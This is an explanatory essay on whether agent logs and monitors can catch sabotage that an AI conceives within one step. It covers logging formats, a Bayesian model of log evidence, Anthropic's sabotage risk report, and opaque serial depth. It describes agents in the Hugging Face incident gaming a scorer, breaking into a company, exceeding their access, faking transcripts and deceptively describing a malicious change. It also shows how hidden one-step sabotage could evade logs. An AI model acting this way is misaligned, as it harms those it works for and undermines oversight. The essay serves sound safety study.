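# Sabotage Within a Single AI Agent Step and the Limits of Logging

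## What does a modular AI agent record, and what happens between two records?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. Agents search files, run commands, edit code and send messages, often for many turns without a person stepping in. Most have separate parts: the language model, stores of notes and past work, a set of tools, and the program that moves text between these. Because the parts exchange text, engineers can keep a copy of each exchange. People who run agents use these logs to find out what an agent did. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of the surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them by their own account. The report lists audit trails of complete action sequences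 among the requirements for such governance.

Logs of this kind record the language model's inputs and outputs, but the computation in between leaves no text unless the model writes some. This gap matters most for sabotage, meaning a deliberate act by an AI system that damages the work or systems people trusted it with. If a model could form the idea of a harmful code change and write that change within a single turn, every record up to that turn would look ordinary, and the only trace would be the change itself. Whether a model can do this depends a good deal on what counts as a single turn, so a few terms need defining first.

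### From a token to an agent step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in code, also brackets and operators). Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the surrounding software picks one. One run of the network from input to next token is called a forward pass. During the pass, a stack of layers processes long lists of numbers that a person could not read as text.

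The model runs one forward pass for each token it writes. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, the model outputs a token, takes the whole sequence so far as input, and outputs the next token. A model call is one request to the model together with all the text it returns, so a call that returns 400 tokens contains 400 forward passes. People often treat a call and a pass as the same thing, which causes much of the disagreement over what a model can do "in one go".

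Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. This is reasoning text in which they restate the problem, try approaches and check results. It consists of ordinary tokens and comes out of the same call as the answer. The model uses it as scratch paper, because whatever it has written becomes input for the passes that follow.

The scaffold is the program around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also calls it an "agent harness", defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. An agent step is one turn of the scaffold's loop, in which it assembles the inputs, calls the model, and carries out the action that the model's text names. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), a study of agents that repair programs,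 treats an agent's log as a sequence of triples, each containing a thought, an action and a result. One triple is roughly one agent step. However, the "thought" is text that the model wrote, and it may leave out some of the computation behind the action.

### The parts of an agent

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to store any information the agent will need later. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a useful framework, CoALA, for describing how agents do this. CoALA draws partly on older work in AI, particularly Soar, an architecture in which hand-written rules act on a small working memory backed by larger long-term memories. In CoALA, a language model does much of what the rules did in Soar.

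CoALA has four kinds of memory. Working memory holds what the agent needs at the moment, such as its current goal, the latest observations and the results of recent reasoning. It is a data structure in the scaffold, which copies some of it into a prompt template for each model call. Episodic memory keeps experience from earlier work, such as the history of a previous session. Semantic memory keeps facts, which for a coding agent might be manuals or notes about the codebase. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things. It consists of the scaffold's code, which an engineer can read, and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training that nobody can print out in readable form.

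The agent's actions are either internal or external. The internal actions are retrieval, reasoning and learning. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning runs the model over the contents of working memory and puts the result back there. Learning writes to long-term memory by adding a note, changing the scaffold's code or adjusting the weights. External actions, which CoALA calls grounding, reach things outside the agent, such as a website, a robot arm, a person in a chat or a file in somebody's repository.

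The agent's parts work together in a repeated decision cycle. In the planning stage, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them and selects one. It then executes that action, receives an observation and starts again. Agents differ a lot in how much of this cycle they make explicit. Among the examples Sumers and colleagues discuss, Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects over repeated model calls, while ReAct, a simple early design, reasons once and then acts, with no evaluation or selection stage.

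That difference affects oversight. If an agent proposes in one call and evaluates in another, the text of the proposal has to pass through working memory, where the scaffold can log it. If one call does the proposing, weighing and choosing, the log has no separate records of the steps that the CoALA diagram shows as boxes. Sumers and colleagues argue for modular agents mainly because modules make agents easier to compare and reuse. The extra records are a by-product, and an agent's design can look thoroughly modular even if the agent makes most of its decisions inside one part.

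### What engineers log

The interface log records what passes between the model, its memory stores and the other modules. Engineers already aim to make it complete. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes the usual practice as structured logging of every model call, tool call, memory read or write, and decision branch. The logging tool in the research set-up of *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records more, including the system prompt, the complete context before each call, the request exactly as the scaffold sent it, every tool definition and tool call, and any change to the files in the workspace. For each memory, it also records how the scaffold selected it, rendered it, put it into the prompt and modified it. The agent cannot see the logging tool. With such a log, a researcher can look up what the model was given instead of guessing from the result.

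Ordinary deployments may keep far less. The *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring, list the fields that a log should have for a model call, a retrieval or a tool call. Under these conventions, which are still in development, logging software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and count as sensitive. Capturing the arguments and results of tool calls is also opt-in. For production systems where size or sensitivity is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log.

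### One step of a coding agent

An invented example makes the gap easier to see. A company's billing program puts the wrong due date on invoices that it issues on the last day of a month. Someone files a ticket, and a coding agent picks it up. The scaffold searches the agent's notes and retrieves one from an earlier session, which explains where the date functions live and how the team likes its tests. It reads the file that the ticket names. It then builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the ticket, the note and the file, and calls the model. The model returns a one-sentence message and a tool call that asks the scaffold to replace certain lines of the file. The scaffold makes the edit and stores the result. (In many agents the model itself would have to ask for the file, which would add an earlier step with a call of its own. Here the scaffold fetches it, so that everything fits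 into one step.)

| Moment in the step | A log that keeps content | Typical fields under OpenTelemetry's default |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the note | The search query and the note | An identifier for the store |
| Reading the file | The file's name and contents | The name of the tool |
| Input to the model | Instructions, ticket, note and file, word for word | The model's name and the number of input tokens |
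| Between input and output | No entry | No entry |
| Output of the model | The message and the requested edit | The number of output tokens and the reason the model stopped |
| Making the edit | The changed lines and the result | The name of the tool |

The fourth row is the same in both columns, and a richer format does not fill it. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common log format that covers Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and several other coding agents, has fields in each agent step for the message, the reasoning text, the tool calls with their arguments, the observation, the token counts and the cost. It also has an optional field for log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token it wrote. Log-probabilities are about as close as the format gets to the inside of the network, and they still describe its output. Harbor's validator for these logs checks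 that the steps run in order, that the timestamps have the right form and that each result matches a tool call, so a well-formed log that records a harmful edit still passes.

Wang and colleagues find much the same pattern across research systems. Their survey compares sixteen approaches to agent logging on ten criteria. The approaches commonly record inputs, outputs, timing and execution context, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. The survey counts reasoning as recorded only if the agent explicitly exposed it, for instance in a plan or a stated rationale. Prompts, responses and actions alone do not qualify. None of the ten criteria covers computation inside the network.

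Some of the field's terms suggest that logs capture more than this. *AgentTrace* (2026) sorts log records into operational, contextual and "cognitive" ones and requires them to be faithful to the agent's internal as well as its external behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe the system as wrapping the agent's public methods and its exchanges with the model, so "internal" here means internal to the agent, not to the model. Another system in the survey, Watson, reconstructs candidate reasoning afterwards from the logged inputs and outputs. This may well help an engineer debug, but the survey points out that the reasoning is inferred and that the original agent never emitted it.

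Now suppose the edit corrects the due dates, as the ticket asked, but also harms the company by changing how the program behaves in a case the ticket never mentioned. Almost every entry in the table stays the same. The scaffold retrieved the same note and read the same file, and the model's input is identical because the scaffold finished it before the model produced anything. The output may be a few tokens longer, but otherwise only the text of the edit differs. A log that keeps content includes that text in full, while a log on OpenTelemetry's default settings omits it.

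So a good interface log records the harmful act but not its purpose. Models also make mistakes, and a careless edit with an unwanted side effect would leave the same entries as a deliberate one. From these records alone, an investigator could establish that the edit was bad, but not that it was sabotage.

### Three meanings of "inside one step"

The claim that a model conceived and carried out the bad edit "inside one step" can mean at least three things, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

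In the strictest sense, sabotage within a single step happens inside one forward pass. One pass produces only one token, so it cannot produce the whole edit. But the turn towards harm could happen in a single pass, if the computation settles on a token that belongs to the bad edit and not to the honest one, before any text exists that would explain why. Researchers can estimate from the network's design how much reasoning fits into one pass, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure of this limit.

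A looser meaning is inside one call in which the model writes no reasoning. The model goes straight to the edit, which might take a hundred or more passes, and each pass can build on the part of the edit already written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every token as a readable point, so by their measure the longest stretch of hidden computation in such a call is still a single pass. They acknowledge that this rests on a judgement. One test they suggest for whether something is readable is whether a person can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Half a line of code does poorly on that test because, although it is legible as code, it may reveal nothing about why the model is writing it. The question is then whether the relevant kind of harmful edit is simple enough for a model to produce without written reasoning.

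Calling a model without reasoning is normal. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation on chain of thought in Claude models, users can switch reasoning off on Claude Sonnet 5, and on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the highest effort levels. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable models don't allow this. But even these models adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the task, and they may skip reasoning on simple requests, which might well include a small date fix.

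The third meaning is inside a single call in which the model wrote out its reasoning, but nobody kept or read the text. That text could contain pages of planning in plain English, and the interface log would look exactly as it does in the table. Limits on hidden computation hardly matter in this case, because the model could write down as many intermediate steps as it needed. The question is whether the reasoning text is kept, and who holds it.

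Anthropic states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes, but newer models return an empty field by default. Users pay for the full reasoning either way, so they can tell from the token count that the model reasoned, and roughly at what length. The response also includes the full text in encrypted form. The scaffold sends it back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from it. The billing company's own log can therefore hold the complete reasoning behind the edit in a block that the company cannot read, and the content of that block can shape later steps.

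### Checking the route and checking the edit

Overseers can check the billing agent in two ways. Process-level oversight uses the agent's logs, memory and stated plans to check how it reached an action. Action-level review checks the action itself, in this case the changed lines of code and what they do when the program runs.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between transcripts and outcomes when testing agents. A transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including outputs, tool calls and reasoning, while the outcome is the state of the world at the end. An agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying it has made a booking, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The same article gives an example of a coding task about a login flaw that uses both kinds of checks. One looks for evidence that the agent read the relevant files, made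 an edit and ran the tests. Others run the tests independently and analyze the code automatically.

The bad date edit would easily pass the checks on the route, because the agent worked on the right ticket, retrieved a relevant note, opened the right file and used a tool it had permission to use. If the harm arose within one forward pass, or in a call without reasoning, the log contains nothing more about the route. If the model reasoned at length, there is also the reasoning to read, provided that someone with access kept it. A reviewer of the action needs none of this, but she has to notice that some of the changed lines don't belong in a fix for due dates.

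## When do logs of memory and modules reveal sabotage, and when do they not?

Some researchers think that building an agent from parts makes it safer, because parts that exchange text leave something for people to read. Their case rests on four premises:

1. An agent that follows a plan over many steps has to keep the plan outside the model.
2. It keeps the plan as ordinary text.
3. The text passes through interfaces that the scaffold controls, and the scaffold can log it there.
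4. A person, or another language model, can read the log.

Overseers can therefore read any plan that an agent follows over many steps. This would be valuable because many of the ways an AI agent could do great damage require a long plan. It would not help overseers catch a harmful edit that needs no plan beyond the current call.

### The case for readable agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make this case confidently in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent has a written backstory and a "memory stream", a growing written list of its observations. The language model picks out the memories that matter, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The conclusions and the plan are then added to the memory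 stream. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people for their votes, and anyone can read his plan to find out why.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network inside such an agent is still hard to read. But nobody can read a person's neurons either, and legal investigators still detect hiring discrimination or misuse of force by asking people for their reasons. A language agent's written goals and plans serve as its reasons, and they affect what it does because the scaffold feeds them into later calls.

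They also consider a case close to sabotage. Suppose a future model develops its own goals and, when asked to organize a Valentine's Day party, writes a plan that secretly serves them. They reply that running an agent does not change the model's weights, so the model could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information about it in the agent's memory, and information stored there "would not be secret". A less capable model could check every plan for danger, and the scaffold could stop the agent whenever a plan failed the check. Carlsmith's estimate, from which they start, implies a chance of about 10% that advanced AI, once it exists, escapes human control with catastrophic results. In two numerical illustrations, language agents reduce this to 1.9% or 0.05%.

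Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) arrives at a related view by asking how people should supervise AI systems. Its authors, Stuhlmüller and Byun, distinguish supervising outcomes, which means optimizing a system for good results, from supervising process, which means checking that each part does the right thing for reasons people understand. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its modules were well understood too. Optimizing for outcomes eventually rewards a system for gaming the measurement. A system whose every part has an understood role may avoid that, which is why Stuhlmüller and Byun call supervising process "safety by construction". (The idea is older than their essay. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who took it up after them, got it mainly from Paul Christiano.)

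Their claim, however, holds only to the extent that designers can limit the amount of "black-box compute" and of intermediate state that nobody can interpret. Stuhlmüller and Byun also warn that a system can look modular without meeting this condition. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has one network for representing the board, one for predicting what a move leads to and one for judging positions. The developers trained all three networks together for results, so the parts need not represent anything a person would recognize, even though the design appears to contain a readable "world model".

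Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply about the party has a similar limit, because it concerns *long-term* plans. A model that conceives a harmful edit and writes it in the same call has nothing to store. They also argue that the model would have trouble promoting its own goals because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about the agent's design. This may have been true in Smallville, but it is not true of a coding agent, whose prompt contains its tool definitions. A commenter on the version they posted to the Alignment Forum recalled that Christiano, working on a related design, had worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed defences with significant drawbacks. The commenter asked whether it was reasonable that language agents had prompted no similar discussion.

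### What a clean log is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the log contributes. Suppose a reviewer is looking at one edit by the billing agent. Let S stand for sabotage and H for honest work, including honest mistakes. L is the interface log up to the edit, and A is the edit itself. The odds of sabotage, given what the reviewer has seen, are P(S, L, A) / P(H, L, A). The chain rule of probability splits the top of this fraction into P(S) × P(L | S) × P(A | S, L), and it splits the bottom in the same way. Therefore:

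posterior odds = P(S)/P(H) × P(L | S)/P(L | H) × P(A | S, L)/P(A | H, L)

The posterior odds of sabotage are the prior odds times a log ratio times an action ratio. The log ratio is how many times more likely this log is under sabotage than under honest work. The action ratio is how many times more likely the edit is under sabotage than under honest work, given this log.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one act of sabotage for every 10,000 honest edits, and that the edit under review contains lines that are 50 times more likely under sabotage. If the model conceived the harm in the same call that produced the edit, the log looks the same as it would for an honest edit, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of sabotage are then 1/10,000 × 1 × 50, or 1 to 200. If the agent had instead planned the harm over several sessions and left notes that are 20 times more likely under sabotage,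 the odds would be 1 to 10.

At odds of 1 to 200, a reviewer who investigates every such edit clears 200 honest ones for each harmful one she finds. At odds of 1 to 10, the investigation is much easier to justify. Without evidence from the log, the edit would need an action ratio of 10,000 to reach even odds, and a few lines of code that could also be a mistake are unlikely to have a ratio that high.

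A clean log can also mislead reviewers. The ratio of 20 could arise if planned sabotage leaves suspicious notes 80% of the time, while 4% of honest runs contain something similar by accident. A log without such notes then has a ratio of 20% to 96%, or about 0.21. A reviewer who assumes that sabotage always involves planning will lower the odds of sabotage to 1 to 960. But sabotage within one call leaves such notes only as often as honest work does, so a clean log doesn't change the odds of that kind of sabotage.

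| What the reviewer finds, and what she assumes | Log ratio | Odds of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious notes, all sabotage planned over several sessions | 20 | 1 to 10 |
| Clean log, all sabotage within one call | 1 | 1 to 200 |
| Clean log, half of sabotage planned and half within one call | about 0.60 | about 1 to 330 |
| Clean log, all sabotage planned over several sessions | about 0.21 | 1 to 960 |

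(Every row uses prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and an action ratio of 50.)

For sabotage within one call, the log ratio is about 1 but may not be exactly 1, because the inputs can affect whether a model does harm at all. If a model did harm only when it worked on payment code, logs that mention payment code would be more common among the harmful cases. That would help a reviewer decide which files to examine more closely, but it would not distinguish a harmful edit to the payment code from an honest one.

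Even a log with a ratio of 1 can be worth keeping, because the action ratio depends on it. The ticket about wrong due dates arrived before the model did anything, so it is not evidence of sabotage, but the reviewer can use it to work out what an honest edit should contain. Suppose the edit includes lines that change how the program treats some other case. Those lines could have many good explanations if the reviewer had no ticket, and the action ratio might be only 5. With the ticket, the reviewer can see that nobody asked for them, which raises the ratio to 50 and the odds of sabotage from 1:2,000 to 1:200.

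### Instructions and plans that have to travel

The log ratio can be large when the harm starts outside the model. Suppose someone plants a note in the billing agent's memory with an instruction to treat one customer's invoices differently from then on. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the note and follows it. The model may still form its intention within one call, but the log contains the cause in readable text. A log of memory writes also shows when the note arrived and from which session, so engineers can remove it and look for other sessions that used it.

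Had the instruction come through training, this would not work. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 names this as a limitation of its safeguards. A competent human adversary who poisons the training data could teach the model detailed instructions on which actions to take and how to coordinate them. Those instructions would sit in the weights and need never cross an interface. (Anthropic adds that such a model would still have to adapt to circumstances that the attacker did not foresee.)

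The same report makes a careful version of the argument from interfaces, about plans that spread between instances (separate running copies of one model). Anthropic thinks a single instance is very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within one context window. It would have to enlist others by passing on either the unusual input that made it harmful or a plan with steps and signals for them to follow. The available channels are code changes, internal messages and posts that it asks users to publish. These all carry plain text, which automatic monitors check or employees happen to read. If a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people would have time to step in. The first attempts might also fail, or cause odd behaviour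 that somebody notices. Anthropic also applies the argument to single sessions that outgrow the model's context, where the scaffold has to carry a shortened version forward.

An overseer is more likely to see a plan that is spread across many prompts. Anthropic's automatic monitor for Claude Code covers at least 10% of prompts by most users inside the company. If it covers exactly 10%, chosen at random, the chance that it reads at least one prompt containing the plan is 10% when the plan appears in one prompt, 88% when it appears in 20, and above 99.9% when it appears in 100. The monitor still has to recognize what it reads, but a spread-out plan gives it many chances to do so, while a harmful edit that appears once gives it at most one.

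Instances would not need to pass a plan to one another if each could work it out independently. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at reasoning without visible text to do this often and consistently for a complex plan. Anthropic has since released more capable models, which that judgement does not cover. It also concedes in a footnote that its argument does not directly address "diffuse, simple misaligned actions". A model that slipped small, uncoordinated flaws into unrelated edits would be an example. Against such actions, Anthropic relies mainly on its evidence that the model has no dangerous goals.

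The safeguards are also mostly internal to Anthropic, and the automatic monitors do not cover every internal use. Outside customers can report problems in the ordinary ways, but Anthropic does not monitor their use for sabotage, so the billing company would have to read its own logs.

### What the records of the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a shared store and used it as a message board. The misconduct involved many actions over a long period and left a huge amount of text. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining this material and report on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an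 organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chain of thought.

They could work out from these records who had done what and, to a fair extent, why. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have gone into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and they joined anyway.

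The records also showed harmful requests arriving as inputs. A single coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. An agent's incoming messages showed why it was suddenly working on Hugging Face, which its own task description would not have explained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a similar case across separate test runs, in which agents based on another OpenAI model found access material left by earlier agents and used it to obtain administrator rights.

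When misconduct runs through interfaces, the premises about text and logging hold up reasonably well, though the records in this case were incomplete. The investigators looked for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had short gaps. Most earlier material was gone because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the shared store on July 6, after a first security problem, and the switch erased the messages on a previous board.

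Some of the agents also altered the record. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, which it did not, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The researchers grant that a good enough fake might be undetectable from the transcript, but they would have expected to see some of middling quality too, and they saw none.

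The transcripts were harder to read than one would expect from the argument for readable agents. Many ran to millions of tokens, and the agents wrote to each other in clipped strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without context. The three investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. Those agents made errors, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were based on the same model. In one case, an agent in the attack had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face codebase, with an inaccurate description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that summarized the episode did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first had if anything made the behaviour sound too concerning, because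 other agents on the board had approved the change.

OpenAI also read the logs late. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a security tool alerted the company on July 19 to unusual calls to systems that manage identities and access. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. Messages had been accumulating on the board since July 8. OpenAI had not run its automatic review system on the test in time, but when it later ran the system on some of the transcripts, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

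### The cases that never make the list

The Hugging Face incident is a poor guide to what AI misconduct looks like, because people know about it for being large, lasting for days and damaging another company. A harmful edit that a model conceived and wrote in one call would have none of these features. It would not appear on any list of incidents if nobody spotted the flaw, and anyone who did spot it would probably record it as a bug.

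The table's invented numbers show how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose again that half of all sabotage is planned over several sessions and half happens within one call. Then 95% of the cases with a suspicious log were planned over several sessions, while 83% of the cases with a clean log happened within one call. Someone who studied only the cases with suspicious logs would conclude that sabotage nearly always leaves notes.

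Investigation methods also tend to suit longer incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out how an agent's reasoning evolved, whether it took active steps to deceive people, and whether instances colluded. These are sensible questions for an incident that lasts several days, but a single edit may involve no collusion and very little change in reasoning to trace.

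Anthropic raises this problem about its own evidence. Part of its argument is that earlier Claude models were widely used, and warning signs would probably have turned up if those models had been pursuing harmful goals. But it admits that a model might decide it cannot risk getting caught and act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months, in which case the absence of warning signs would not be enough to show that the model is safe. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that models at or below the level of early 2026 would reach this point without some intermediate failures, which is close to what Wijk and colleagues say about faked transcripts.

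This argument is reasonable for log tampering, where a clumsy attempt looks like tampering. It seems weaker for code, where a clumsy attempt to hide a flaw looks like a careless edit, and reviewers routinely fix those without asking whether they were intentional. The intermediate failures could therefore occur without anyone recognizing them as warnings. This is not evidence that one-step sabotage is happening, but it does make the shortage of known cases weak evidence that it isn't. It therefore makes sense to ask directly what a model can work out before it has written anything down.

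## How much reasoning can a model do before anything is written down?

Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers. A transformer can do a huge number of computations in parallel, but its layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence, each using the result of the last. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is the main theoretical reason to expect long plans to show up in text. The argument is strong for ordinary transformers but weaker for some newer designs, and the limit offers little protection against harm that takes only a few steps.

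### Up through the layers, forward through the tokens

A model's computation is like a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. The model turns each token into a list of numbers at the bottom of its column, and every layer updates that list. Within a layer, an operation called attention collects numbers from the columns of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each column separately. Information can therefore move up a column or forward to later columns, but it cannot move down.

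Models cache many of these numbers so that they don't have to recompute the earlier columns for every new token. A later column can use a cached number only at the height where the earlier column produced it, so a model can't use the cache to continue unwritten reasoning indefinitely from token to token. If a model with 26 layers needs 20 of them to reach some intermediate result, later tokens can use that result only in the six layers that remain.

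Output from the top layer can return to the lower layers only as a written token. At the top of a column, the software picks a token, which enters the bottom of the next column and goes through every layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a bottleneck because any computation with more sequential steps than the layers allow has to pass through it.

Suppose the billing agent needs to find which function finally sets the due date on an invoice. The first function calls a second, which calls a third, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before. If each lookup took two layers (an invented figure), a model with 26 layers could follow at most 13 calls before it had to answer. If it wrote down the name of each function it found, it could continue for as long as it had room to write. Finding which of 500 functions mention due dates would be much easier, because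 no check depends on another and the model can do them side by side.

### What written steps add in theory

Computer scientists study limits of this kind with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Depth corresponds to the time the circuit would need if every gate worked as soon as its inputs arrived. AC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Each AND or OR gate in these circuits may take any number of inputs. AC⁰ is quite restrictive and excludes, for example, the problem of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

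*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per stored number can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it answers immediately. This limit holds even if the layers widen polynomially as the input grows. If the same kind of transformer can write T intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. With a polynomial number of tokens, this includes every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

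The proof of the second result has the model write one token for each gate. The model uses attention to fetch the gate's two input values, combines them in the feed-forward network and writes down the output. Each output re-enters the grid at the bottom, so the next gate starts from depth zero however deep the original circuit is.

A very short chain of thought adds little. Li and colleagues show that if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays within AC⁰. Suppose each token is a 0 or a 1 and the model writes log₂ n of them for an input of length n. There are only n possible chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a somewhat different model of transformers, and also shows that a number of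 steps proportional to the input's length adds considerably more.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was addition with a remainder, which can be done in parallel. The other three appear to need sequential steps, such as working out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Models that could not write intermediate steps mostly scored about 20% on the shuffles, the same as guessing, while models that wrote the running result solved the task. Because a chain of thought also gives a model more examples to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to build on them. These did worse on all the serial tasks than the models that wrote their steps.

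Written tokens help a model reason only if they carry results. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Their theory explains that the dots add columns to the grid but don't carry any results back to the bottom.

These results have limits when applied to a real agent. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so they don't determine how many function calls a particular model can follow in a particular file. They also show that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, but not that training would find them. For models whose numerical precision grows with the input, the advantage of written steps depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

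### Counting the steps in an actual network

To compare real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each network as a circuit whose gates do simple arithmetic, and count the steps. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a basic function to a single number. They don't count layers because people disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do much more than others. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest one. They exclude circuits vastly larger than the network, because otherwise a giant table of ready-made answers would make any computation look shallow.

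An analyst then marks certain points in the circuit as readable, always including the input and the final output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that runs from one readable point to another without passing through a third. In an ordinary transformer, every token counts as readable, so the chain never extends beyond one forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

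- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which makes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, which makes 3.

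The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If someone could read the second hidden layer's outputs, the network would still do nine steps, but its opaque serial depth would be six.

The same method gives a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, the smallest and largest of the Google models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, mainly because developers also make models wider as they scale them up. Both figures are upper bounds, since nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for networks of this size.

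Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n steps. A feed-forward network adds up lists whose length depends on D, the size of the list of numbers that represents each token, while attention also adds over all T tokens in the text. A model with L layers therefore has an opaque serial depth of O(L(log T + log D)), where the O means that constant factors are left out. For Gemma 3 1B, the full formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. A much longer context therefore lets an agent consider far more material in one pass, but do almost no more reasoning in sequence.

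A single useful step of reasoning, such as looking up which function another function calls, would take many of the 4,490 operations, so that figure is not the number of thoughts that fit into a pass. In a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B, the longest path has 169 operations, and 82 of those are part of normalization, which only rescales numbers to keep them in a workable range. Most of the rest are multiplications and additions inside attention and the feed-forward network.

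### Redwood's version of the measure

The biggest judgement call is which points to mark as readable. Redwood Research proposes a stricter rule for this, so that AI companies could report comparable figures for their models. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to imitate human-made material there, the outputs are limited to tokens that got their meaning from that training, and nobody has changed the model so that the tokens encode other data, such as its internal numbers. Redwood calls the resulting measure NLS depth, short for depth separated by "natural-language-rooted" nodes.

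This rule depends only on a model's design, so a company can work out the figure before training the model. But under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish. NLS depth measures how far a model could reason between two pieces of text, and a low figure does not guarantee that anyone could understand the text.

Redwood also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. This reduces the figure for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is exactly the same. The absolute numbers therefore mean little on their own, and comparisons make sense only between models that analysts measured in the same way. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

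NLS depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, D = 1,152 and T = 32,768, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count.

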